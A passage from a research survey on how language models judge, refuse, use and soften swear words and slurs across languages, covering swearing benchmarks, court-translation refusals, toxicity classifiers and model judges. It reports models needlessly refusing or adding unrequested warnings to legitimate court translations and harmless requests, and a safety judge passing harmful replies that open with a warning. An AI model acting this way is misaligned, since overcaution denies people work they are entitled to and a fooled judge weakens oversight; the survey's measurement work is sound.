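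One pair of slurs provides weak evidence against carry-over. Habib and colleagues matched a Bangla slur about dark skin with the best-known English slur for Black people. Two of the five models avoided repeating the English slur, but all five repeated the Bangla one. If the models had treated the two words as equivalent, they should have avoided them about equally often. This is only one pair, though, and a model may be willing to quote a word that it would rate as extremely offensive.

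The matched pairs can't be used for the partial-correlation test. Nobody asked English speakers to rate the English expressions, so there is no English ranking to compare with the models' ratings. Collecting those ratings now would not help much, because Habib and colleagues chose English expressions to match the Bangla ones in communicative purpose and perceived severity. If they succeeded, English speakers would put the pairs in nearly the same order as Bangla speakers do, and a model that followed English standards would also appear to follow Bangla ones.

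If the English and native rankings are identical, r_he is 1 and the partial correlation formula divides by zero. If they correlate at 0.95, a model that correlates at 0.60 with the native ranking must correlate with the English ranking at between 0.32 and 0.82. A change of 0.05 in the model's correlation with the English ranking, which noise could easily cause, would then move the partial correlation by 0.20, compared with 0.07 if the English and native rankings correlated at only 0.50. A good test therefore needs many words that the two groups of speakers rank differently, and matching the pairs for severity removes those words.

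### How unusual a correlation of 0.60 is

The correlation of about 0.60 with Bangla speakers doesn't by itself show that the models were using a foreign standard. Models often disagree with English speakers about as much when rating English words, where English influence can't be the explanation. The ten models in *Machine individuality* rated English words for properties such as valence, arousal and concreteness, and their average correlations with English-speaking raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. This isn't a direct comparison, because the properties didn't include tabooness or offensiveness.

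Models' agreement with people varies at least as widely for whole texts. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) compared now-outdated models with people on several datasets of offensive language and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.85. In three of the datasets, the models matched the group's labels better than individual raters did. A correlation of 0.60 is within this range, although a text gives a model more information than a single word does.

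*Machine individuality* also suggests that some order errors are specific to individual models. It separates a model's tendency to rate high or low overall, which is a level error, from its deviations on particular words. These word-specific deviations made up an average of 16.9% of the variation in the ratings, and a model's own deviations on other properties predicted its deviations on a given property better than other models' deviations did. If English-heavy training caused most of the errors in Bangla, different models should tend to misplace the same expressions in the same direction. Habib and colleagues' averages for individual expressions show that this happened in the most extreme cases, but not how often it happened across the other expressions.

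*What's Taboo for You?* (2025) studied taboo language without using ratings. Linguists collected expressions of differing sensitivity, found sentences containing them online and had a model paraphrase the sentences without telling it to soften them. Human experts and automated methods then sorted the results into classes of sensitivity. This can show whether a model makes language milder, but the classes are too broad to show whether it ranks one strong swear word above another by English standards.

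Most of the material for a proper test already exists. Spanish and Italian are good candidates because Sulpizio and colleagues have published native ratings for both, and models perform well in both languages, so errors are less likely to come from weak Spanish or Italian. A model could also judge the same sets of six words far more quickly than the human raters did. The test still needs a checked set of English equivalents, because the glosses that came with the ratings aren't reliable enough. Bilingual speakers would have to translate the words, and English speakers would have to rate any translations missing from the existing English lists, such as translations of Italian blasphemies.

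## Refusal and use of swear words from different languages

Besides asking for ratings, researchers have counted how often models agree to use swear words from different languages. A model that judged Spanish words by their English equivalents should be more reluctant to write *coño* than insults that Spanish speakers consider worse but whose English translations are milder.

### Asking models to swear in eight languages

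In *SweEval*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models from 2023 and 2024, so their results describe an older generation. They wrote 109 tasks in English, 75 of them formal, such as emails and medical reports, and 34 informal, such as text messages. Each prompt included an instruction to use a particular swear word. In one task, a tenant complains to a landlord about leaking pipes, and in another, a child tells a grandparent about winning a spelling competition.

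The researchers put 25 swear words from each of eight languages into every prompt, which made 2,725 prompts per language. Only the swear word changed, and the rest of the prompt stayed in English. They checked the replies by hand and counted a reply as harmful if it completed the task and contained the swear word. Refusals, irrelevant replies and replies that left the word out all counted as harmless. The harmful rate is the share of replies that were harmful:

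| Model | English | French | German | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3-small | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
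| Average of all 13 models | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

All 13 models had their lowest rate in English. If they had treated each foreign word exactly like its English equivalent, and the eight lists had been equally strong, the rates should have been about the same in every language.

### Why the models used foreign swear words more often

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models avoided the English words more often because they understood them better. The averages broadly fit such a recognition gap, since the rates of use are highest for three Indian languages with relatively little training text.

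Better evidence comes from a second version of the test, in which the researchers spelled the Hindi, Marathi, Bengali and Gujarati words in the Latin alphabet, as people often do online. The rate rose in 37 of the 52 combinations of model and language. Llama-3.1-70B's rate for Hindi words rose from 0.52 to 0.77, and Phi-3-small's rate for Gujarati words rose from 0.32 to 0.58, but Mixtral-8x22B's rate fell in all four languages. Changing the alphabet doesn't change how offensive Hindi speakers find a word or what its closest English equivalent is, so a model that uses the word more often in one spelling has probably failed to recognise it in that spelling.

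The tone of the prompts provides another clue. Some tasks were cheerful and others angry, and the same tasks appeared in every language. These are the numbers of replies in which five of the models used the word:

| Model | English words, cheerful tasks | Hindi words, cheerful tasks | English words, angry tasks | Hindi words, angry tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 239 | 651 | 266 | 254 |
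| Llama-3-8B | 469 | 615 | 442 | 317 |
| Llama-3-70B | 749 | 976 | 1,071 | 989 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 434 | 625 | 615 | 529 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 510 | 690 | 795 | 732 |

In these five models, all the extra swearing in Hindi came from cheerful tasks. In angry tasks, they used the Hindi words slightly less often than the English ones. One explanation is that an angry prompt makes it obvious that an unfamiliar word is an insult, while in a cheerful prompt the model can mistake it for a nickname. Some replies fit this explanation. In one, a violin teacher calls a student by an obscene Marathi insult and then adds "a gem of a student who shines bright with every note".

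The models' failure to learn the words well can't explain all of the results. Spanish has far more training text than Hindi, yet the two languages had similar average rates. A higher rate in Spanish could also mean that a model had correctly learned that many Spanish swear words are milder than their English equivalents. Llama-3.1-70B used the words more often than Llama-3.1-8B in all eight languages, although the larger model has presumably learned them better. It may do what users ask more often, or the smaller one may have given more irrelevant replies, which counted as harmless.

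A model can also detect harm and still comply. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found this for Indic languages, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found it more widely. Harmful and harmless requests could be told apart inside the models in all 23 languages tested, including those in which the models often answered harmful requests. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for harm, the models refused more often, though the signal had to be strengthened more in languages with less training text. These tests used whole requests, and a model that recognises a harmful request in Marathi may still not recognise a particular Marathi insult.

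### Why the harmful rate can't reveal a ranking

Llama-3.1-70B's harmful rate in English was 0.48. A model that always used the 12 mildest of the 25 English words and never the other 13 would score 0.48, and so would one that used only the 12 worst. Like a count of toxic passages, the harmful rate therefore doesn't distinguish mild words from severe ones.

Patel and colleagues asked native speakers how severe each word was, but they report no severity ratings. They say the words are widely considered highly offensive, although the examples they print vary widely in severity. The French examples include a phrase that roughly means "that's bullshit" and an obscene insult about the listener's mother, and they count both the same.

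The eight lists may also differ in how offensive their words are. The printed English examples include "dickhead" and "son of a bitch", which are much milder than the worst slurs, and nobody has checked whether the Hindi list is equally mild. If one language's list is more offensive, a model could refuse more often in that language while applying the same standard.

Some of the items don't fit the tasks either. One prompt asks for a loving message to a husband that addresses him by a French phrase meaning "f*** off", and another calls a student by the German equivalent. Both phrases are commands, so they don't work as names for people. One of the Spanish insults has the wrong grammatical gender. A model that left out such a phrase may have been correcting bad writing, but its reply would count as harmless.

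Because the tasks were in English, the test also can't show how a model behaves when a Spanish speaker asks in Spanish for a Spanish text. A reader of an English email may not understand a Gujarati obscenity, which arguably makes it less offensive there than in a Gujarati email. The task also matters. In the Bangla study, models asked to explain offensive terms repeated the Bangla and English ones equally often.

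The measure also counts every use of a listed word as harm, whoever asks for it and however mild it is locally. Patel and colleagues had businesses in mind, and a company may well want no swearing in its emails. But their tasks also include stories, gossip and messages between friends, where users might reasonably want some. Suppose the Spanish list contained *coño*. A model that correctly treated it as mild, and used it when asked, would get a worse score than one that refused because it treated the word as a grave obscenity. Training a model to lower its harmful rate could therefore make it less accurate about how offensive Spanish words are.

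Llama-3.1-70B used the English swear words in 45% of formal tasks and 54% of informal ones. Patel and colleagues conclude that models swear more in formal contexts, but they compared the number of replies containing swear words, and more than twice as many tasks were formal as informal.

A different analysis could still produce a ranking from this design. Each word appears in 109 prompts, so a researcher could calculate how often a model used each one and sort the words from most to least avoided. Sulpizio and colleagues published native speakers' ratings for French, German and Spanish, which would cover any words on both lists. With only 25 words, chance would still have a large effect on the partial correlation with English, so the researcher would need to add more words. Patel and colleagues released their data, which would make this relatively easy.

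### Softening without refusing

*What's Taboo for You?* measured how much GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, softened offensive language when it didn't refuse. The researchers took 599 English expressions from specialist dictionaries, focusing on slurs for Black, gay and transgender people and insults for women. They found 23,347 sentences containing these expressions in a large collection of web text, then asked the model to paraphrase each sentence three times without telling it to be polite.

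GPT-4o mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about 0.3%, which by itself suggests that it has almost no difficulty with offensive language. To find out how paraphrasing had changed the language, ten linguists, all native English speakers, sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. Two linguists classified each sentence without knowing whether it was a paraphrase.

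After paraphrasing, only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo, and 51.6% were informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or polite. The mildest class changed least, and 87.1% of its sentences stayed in that class. In one example, the model replaced a slur for gay men with "individual".

Two linguists can disagree about the same sentence, so some sentences would change class even if the model changed nothing. Such disagreement should move about as many sentences to harsher classes as to milder ones. The researchers tested this and found that far more moved to milder classes than chance could explain.

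It's harder to know how much of the softening comes from safety training. A paraphrase has to use different words, and a slur may have few synonyms of equal force. A person might also write something milder, but the study did not test this. Comparing the model with people, or with a version without safety training, would separate the effect of the training from that of the task.

The four classes also rank profanity and obscenity (taboo) as more offensive than slurs (derogatory), whereas people in Britain and New Zealand rated racial slurs as worse than most swearing. If the model had replaced an obscene word with a slur, that would have counted as softening under the linguists' labels.

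Automatically checking for softening is difficult even in English. When six small open models applied the same labels, their labels matched the linguists' on 35% to 52% of the sentences. A simple classifier trained on the linguists' labels did slightly better, at 55%.

The study covers only English, so it can't show whether English standards affect other languages. The same procedure would work in Spanish and might be a more natural test than asking for ratings. A researcher could have a model paraphrase Spanish film dialogue and record which swear words it removes. If the model removed *coño* more often than insults that Spaniards consider worse, and did the same with other words whose English equivalents are harsher, it would be softening the dialogue by English standards.

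### Translating court rulings

Lawyers and court staff have good reason to want offensive or disturbing text translated faithfully. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries, and its staff often run into refusals and unrequested warnings. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, measured how often this happens and whether it depends on the language.

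The researchers started with more than 15,000 public rulings in criminal cases and kept long paragraphs that contained at least one term from a list of obscene, sexual and violent words. Three language models helped to choose the 100 most severe of the 648 paragraphs that remained. Of these 100, 71 were originally in German and 29 in French. Another model, Grok 4.3, translated them so that each was available in German, French, Italian and English. The researchers chose Grok because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages.

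They then separately varied the languages of the passage, the requested output and the instruction. They ran each of the resulting 5,200 prompts three times on each of five open models. A panel of three other models decided by majority vote whether each reply was a refusal or contained a warning.

Qwen3 32B never refused or added a warning. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of summaries and 7.0% of translations, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 7.2% and 6.4%. Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it attached a warning to 26.5% of its translations.

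The language of the output made a large difference in some models. These are the results for translations:

| Model and behaviour | Into German | Into French | Into Italian | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, refusals | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS, refusals | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3, warnings | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus, warnings | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
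| Gemma 4, warnings | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

All three models that added warnings did so most often in English and least often in Italian. But Llama refused most often when writing French, and GPT-OSS refused least often when writing English. A model that applied one fixed standard to a passage's content should have reacted about equally often in all four languages. Wuhrmann and colleagues think each model's pattern reflects safety training that covered the languages unevenly.

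Translation could also have caused some of these differences. Each passage was written in one language and machine-translated into the others, which may have made the wording harsher or milder. The researchers checked a sample of the translations but warn against relying too heavily on comparisons between languages. No passage was originally in Italian, so Grok translated every Italian version.

The effect of the instruction's language is easier to isolate, because the passage stayed the same. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage, instead of the language of the requested output, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A French clerk who asks in French for a German translation of a French ruling is therefore more likely to get a refusal than one who asks in German. This is another reason not to assume that SweEval's results with English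 instructions predict what happens when people write in their own language.

These refusals mostly concern what happened in the cases, not the words used in the rulings. In the final set, 89% of the passages were about sexual offences or offences against minors, and the other 11% were about physical violence. The larger pool included passages about insults, which would have been the most useful for studying swearing, but none were severe enough to make the final 100. Because the passages were selected for severity, the refusal rates don't apply to the court's ordinary work.

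When Wuhrmann and colleagues gave Llama a one-sentence description of its role as an assistant at the court, its refusal rate halved on a sample that included many prompts it had reacted to before. A longer description that explicitly permitted disturbing content reduced warnings more than refusals. Llama and the other models also sometimes answered the same prompt differently. About 27% of the variation in refusals and warnings came from chance differences between repeated attempts, so a researcher who asks only once per language could mistake chance for a difference between languages.

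### Harmless requests in other languages

Models can also refuse requests that contain nothing offensive. If English-centred safety training made them generally too strict in other languages, such refusals should be more common outside English, and models from different developers should tend to be strict in the same languages. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese developers, on 768 requests in English, Spanish, German, French, Hindi, Swahili, Chinese and Portuguese.

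Three-quarters of the requests involved gaining power or reducing someone else's, for example by winning a promotion that displaces a superior. These requests specified no harmful or illegal methods. The others were requests a cautious assistant might decline for different reasons, such as dark fiction or one-sided arguments on divisive subjects. The average refusal rate across the models differed by at most five percentage points among the eight languages for any type of request.

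Individual models differed much more. The gap between the languages in which a model refused most and least was clearly larger than chance would produce, but one model might be strictest in Hindi and another in German. When Martorell and colleagues ranked the languages by refusal rate for each model, the average correlation between two models' rankings was between −0.01 and 0.13, depending on the developers' countries. The models therefore had no common tendency to be strict outside English. On requests that didn't involve power, models tended to refuse most in English and Hindi, which were tied, and least in Swahili. This resembles the earlier result for GPT-5.2, which refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili.

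Language models produced and checked the translations, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary test with eight models, reasoning reduced refusals. The requests also had nothing to do with swearing. The results therefore show whether a model is stricter in one language than another, which could produce a level error, but not how it would rank a language's swear words.

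*How I Aligned Your Model* tested models on requests that resemble harmful ones but have harmless details. Across 60 languages, Gemma 4 refused 3.2% of them, Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%, Llama 3.3 refused 7.7% and GPT-OSS 20B refused 31.8%. GPT-OSS was also among the models least likely to answer the harmful versions. Fluent speakers of 11 languages reviewed a sample and agreed only 65% of the time that a request was harmless. Some of the refusals were therefore probably reasonable, so the true rates of needless refusal may be lower.

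The same researchers found that safety training in many languages can make a model refuse harmless requests. After they trained Olmo-3-7B on examples in 44 languages, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Direct preference optimisation on the model's own answers then reduced the latter only to 19.8%. A developer who tried to fix the weak refusals in SweEval by adding more examples of refusing foreign swear words could likewise make the model refuse harmless requests for slang or film subtitles.

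Other tests found fewer needless refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports that models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests in languages with little training text. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest, refused 0.44% overall, with higher rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Medical questions often mention body parts, so the low rates are some evidence that newer models don't refuse clinical questions because of anatomical words. They might still react to the same words in a joke or an insult.

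Needless refusals also seem to be rare in recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from 2026, refuses harmless requests about as rarely as any recent model. *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, down from 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports minimal differences across seven languages in how Mythos Preview handled harmful requests. These results don't measure whether the models soften offensive words.

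## Toxicity scores and model judges outside English

Researchers who collect thousands of replies in several languages can rarely have people read them all, so most use a classifier such as Perspective or a model judge. If that tool rates similar replies as more toxic in one language than in another, a difference in ratings between languages may come from the tool rather than from the model that wrote the replies.

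### How a cut-off turns a score into a decision

A forum that removes comments above a certain toxicity score has to choose the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more toxic comments but also removes more harmless ones. Many sites have faced this choice. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

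The probability that a comment scoring 0.7 is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, and few real forums have such a high share. Suppose 70% of the comments that score 0.7 in the balanced set are toxic, which is odds of 7 to 3. If only 5% of a forum's comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds that a comment scoring 0.7 is toxic fall to 7 to 57, or about 11%.

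The training labels are also looser than Jigsaw's published definition, which requires a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. The labelling scheme accepted either condition alone, so a friendly remark with a swear word could count as toxic even if nobody would leave the discussion over it.

### Why German text scored higher

The best-documented difference between languages concerns German. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, scored about 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in late 2023. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for German and 0.026 for Italian. When they translated the German tweets into English and scored them again, the median fell to 0.012.

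Machine translation might have removed or softened insults, so the researchers also compared Italian tweets with their English translations. In samples of 10,000 tweets, the German tweets typically scored 0.085 higher than their English translations, while the Italian tweets scored about the same as theirs. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. These tweets were originally Italian, so the high German scores can't simply mean that Germans wrote nastier tweets.

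Most tweets in both languages scored far below any usual cut-off, but the difference in scores still affects moderation. A platform that used a cut-off of 0.7 would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across all the cut-offs that Nogara and colleagues tried, the median increase was about 430% for tweets and 410% for users.

Perspective also gave German tweets a few exact scores unusually often. In a separate random sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, scored in September 2022, these repeated values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the German scores. Scores for the other languages were spread smoothly.

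Nogara and colleagues looked for a cause in the text and didn't find one:

- Letters such as *ä* and *ü* weren't responsible, because the repeated values were just as common in German tweets without them and didn't appear in Swedish tweets, which also use such letters.
- Two machine-learning programs that saw only the words of each tweet did no better than chance at predicting which tweets would get a repeated value.
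- The words most associated with the repeated values were very common ones, including the German for "not" and "the", and the values also appeared in tweets without those words.
- Wikipedia summaries scored higher in German than in English and had similar spikes, but summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese had none.

This error mainly shifts the overall level of German scores, and the repeated values suggest that a fault in the classifier caused it. It isn't evidence that Perspective scores German words by English standards. If it did, a German tweet and its English translation should have scored about the same, but the medians differed by a factor of 11. Carry-over from English would also have raised the scores of texts containing words with harsh English equivalents, so it doesn't explain the scores of Wikipedia summaries, which seldom contain swearing.

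The gap between the scores of a German tweet and its translation was widest for the tweets with the highest German scores, so a researcher couldn't correct the error by subtracting a constant. This is partly because a tweet that happens to score too high in German will have both a high score and a wide gap. The repeated values also create ties between tweets that should have different scores. A higher cut-off for German would reduce needless removals, but it couldn't separate the tied tweets.

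### Translated text in other languages

Perspective seems to have scored Portuguese too high, as well as German. In *From One to Many* (2024), a study of how to make language models less toxic, researchers translated 50 hateful English sentences into five other languages with Google Translate. Average scores were highest in German and Portuguese. In Portuguese, 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher than in English, a split that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The researchers checked the Portuguese translations by hand, so poor translation is an unlikely explanation.

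The same thing happened with harmless text. *Aya Model* (2024) introduced a language model that covers 101 languages and tested it with machine translations of harmless English prompts. Perspective scored 0.3% of the English prompts as toxic, and about 5% more of the prompts once they were in German, Hindi, Korean or Portuguese. The comparison probably favours English, because the prompts came from a collection labelled with Perspective's English scores. Prompts chosen for their low scores in one language will tend to score higher in another, even if the classifier is equally strict in both.

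Perspective also made errors in the other direction for Hindi, scoring abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective seems to have failed to recognize the Hindi word as abusive. If it had carried over the English rating, the Hindi word would have scored near 0.97. Perspective may have been worse at telling abusive Hindi from harmless Hindi, which would produce both kinds of error.

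These results also come from different versions of the classifier, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of English prompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed, although the models' answers were the same. The German error of 2022 and 2023 may therefore not be the same size today.

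Li and colleagues also used Perspective, but they compared each language with itself before and after preference training, so a constant error in German would have had little effect on their main result. It would matter more in a study that compared German directly with English.

### What is replacing Perspective

Perspective is due to close at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw has stopped taking requests from new users and isn't helping existing ones move to another service. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the older studies, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to compare new tools with Perspective on those texts.

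No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages to Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. This would be a serious flaw if it were used to judge how strong *coño* is.

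OpenAI offers a free moderation service that sorts text into 13 fixed categories. The company can change the model behind it without changing its name, which would cause the same problem as Jigsaw's silent retraining. Guard models such as Llama Guard are more flexible, because a Spanish forum could write a policy stating that *coño* is mild. The forum would have to test whether the model then treated the word as mild.

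### How often judges agree with people

Government bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, checked a model judge in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how they gave two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and human reviewers then judged the same replies. In six of the ten languages, the judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of labels:

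| Language | Labels on which judge and reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the reply because of the warning. A shortage of training text doesn't explain the order of the languages, since far more text is available in Japanese than in Swahili.

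Differences between the reviewers might explain part of the variation between languages. Each country's institute labelled its own languages, usually with only a few people, so strict reviewers in Japan, for example, would make the judge look worse in Japanese. The Cantonese figure isn't comparable with the others because the Cantonese test left out jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

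None of the categories concerned swearing, but the Cantonese reviewers found that the judge failed to take regional context into account. A judge of Spanish dialogue would need to do so, because speakers in Spain and Chile differ over some words.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Two judges can give most passages the same label without ever agreeing that a passage is offensive. Suppose that two judges read the same 100 Spanish passages and each labels five of them offensive, but they choose different passages. They agree on the 90 passages that neither labeled offensive, so their raw agreement is 90%.

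Chance-corrected agreement compares the raw figure with what the judges would achieve by handing out their labels at random. The best-known version for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each judge labels 95% of the passages acceptable and 5% offensive. With random labels, they would both say "acceptable" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both say "offensive" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the expected agreement is 90.5%. The first row of this table shows the result, and the other two rows show what happens with different labels:

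| Passages both judges call offensive | Passages only one judge calls offensive | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |
| 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the last row, each judge calls half of the passages offensive. The raw agreement is the same as in the first row, but now it shows that the judges can tell the two kinds of passage apart. In the middle row, agreeing on just two offensive passages raises kappa from −0.05 to 0.37, so when one label is rare, kappa depends on a handful of cases. A low kappa may then mean only that the test had too few offensive passages to show whether the judges were any good.

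Exact agreement and kappa can lead to different conclusions about the same judge. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rate how harmful replies were on a five-point scale. A native speaker of each language rated 400 of the same replies. GPT-4o and the native speaker gave exactly the same rating 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi, which suggests that the judge was worst in Hindi. But kappa hardly differed between the languages, at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which may be why it didn't fall along with the exact matches.

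Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, show how much the subject matters. They gave six judges the same replies in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Some replies gave advice or made decisions in areas such as credit and visas. Others responded to prompts about violence, crime and self-harm. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of judges. These are the results for whether a reply was safe:

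| Language | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 79% | −0.01 | 91% | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 75% | −0.03 | 90% | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 78% | −0.04 | 90% | 0.42 |

(The table leaves out French and Farsi because the paper prints identical figures for them on advice, probably by mistake.)

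The judges agreed no better than chance on advice, even in English. Much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give any, while the other judges mostly accepted it. Raw agreement on violence and crime was almost the same in all four languages, but alpha was clearly lower in Hindi and Telugu.

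A judge can also look consistent across languages because it nearly always gives the same answer. Command A's safety verdicts on advice matched across the six languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09.

The judges agreed least on whether a reply was culturally sensitive, the closest of the six criteria to how offensive a word is to local people. For violence and crime, their agreement on this question (alpha) was between −0.04 and 0.03 in every language. The six judges disagreed too much for all of them to be right, but the study had no human labels, so it can't show which were.

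Few researchers who use judges outside English check thoroughly for such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that researchers tended to trust the verdicts too much. Most relied on a single judge, and only one paper combined the verdicts of several.

### How a judge's errors could look like carry-over

Suppose a researcher has a model translate Spanish film dialogue into English and asks a judge which lines the model softened. The model correctly translates *coño* as "damn" in most lines. A judge that ranks Spanish words by their literal English equivalents will think *coño* is much stronger than "damn" and report some of these lines as softened. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

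| | 100 lines with *coño* | 100 lines with a worse insult |
|---|---|---|
| Lines the model really softened | 20 | 20 |
| Other lines the judge reports as softened | 24 | 0 |
| Total reported | 44 | 20 |

The model treated both words alike, but the judge's labels make it seem to soften *coño* more than twice as often. The researcher would conclude that the model applies English standards, when only the judge does. The judge's overall scores don't reveal this error. It labels about 88% of the lines correctly, and its kappa with the true labels is about 0.69, roughly the same as GPT-4o's in the study by Nawal and colleagues.

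A judge can just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a bad translation. If the model and the judge both rank words by English standards, the model might translate *coño* as the c-word, and the judge would not mark the translation as wrong. The risk is probably greatest when both come from the same developer and share training data.

Random errors are less dangerous than errors that vary by language, because they mostly shrink real differences. If a judge mislabels 10% of lines regardless of the word, true softening rates of 60% and 20% will appear as 58% and 26%. When error rates differ by language, they can also create a difference where none exists. With a judge like the one Vij and colleagues tested, a gap of ten percentage points between Japanese and English could come entirely from the judge.

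This matters less when the judge only has to recognise refusals, which is fairly easy. On violence and crime, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judges had an alpha of about 0.9 for whether a reply was a refusal, in all six languages. Counts of refusals are therefore more reliable than judges' ratings of how offensive a text is. Researchers don't need a judge if they ask a model for numerical ratings, or if they only want to know whether a reply contains a word such as *coño*, which a text search can show.

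Softening is harder to measure without a judge. A researcher who uses one should have native speakers label a sample of the same lines, including many that contain mild words with harsh English equivalents. The researcher should then compare the judge's errors on the lines containing such words with its errors on the rest, because an average over all the lines would hide the difference.

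## Safety benchmarks translated from English

The simplest way to compare a model's safety in two languages is to give it the same prompts in both. Researchers often get those prompts by translating an English benchmark, a fixed set of test items with correct answers. If they keep the English answers, the test marks responses by English standards, so it can't detect a model that judges Spanish or Chinese words by those standards.

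### How researchers build a translated benchmark

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers take English prompts with labels such as "harmful" or "harmless".
2. A language model or translation program translates the prompts, and people may check a sample.
3. The researchers give each translation the label of its English original.
4. They run a model on the translations and score it against the labels, often with a classifier or a model judge.

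Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English test sets into 11 languages. The sets cover harmful requests, harmless questions that sound harmful, real conversations and mathematics. They kept the English labels and used a model to judge each answer to a translated request against the English original. They projected that translating some 23,000 items would cost about $97.

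People who check the translations mostly check the wording. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) translated English questions with Google Translate, had 100 of them proofread, and reported about 97% agreement. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) told its checkers to rate how faithful each translation was, "not whether the content is safe or ethical". A checker could mark down a translation for the wrong tone, but nobody asked whether the English label still applied.

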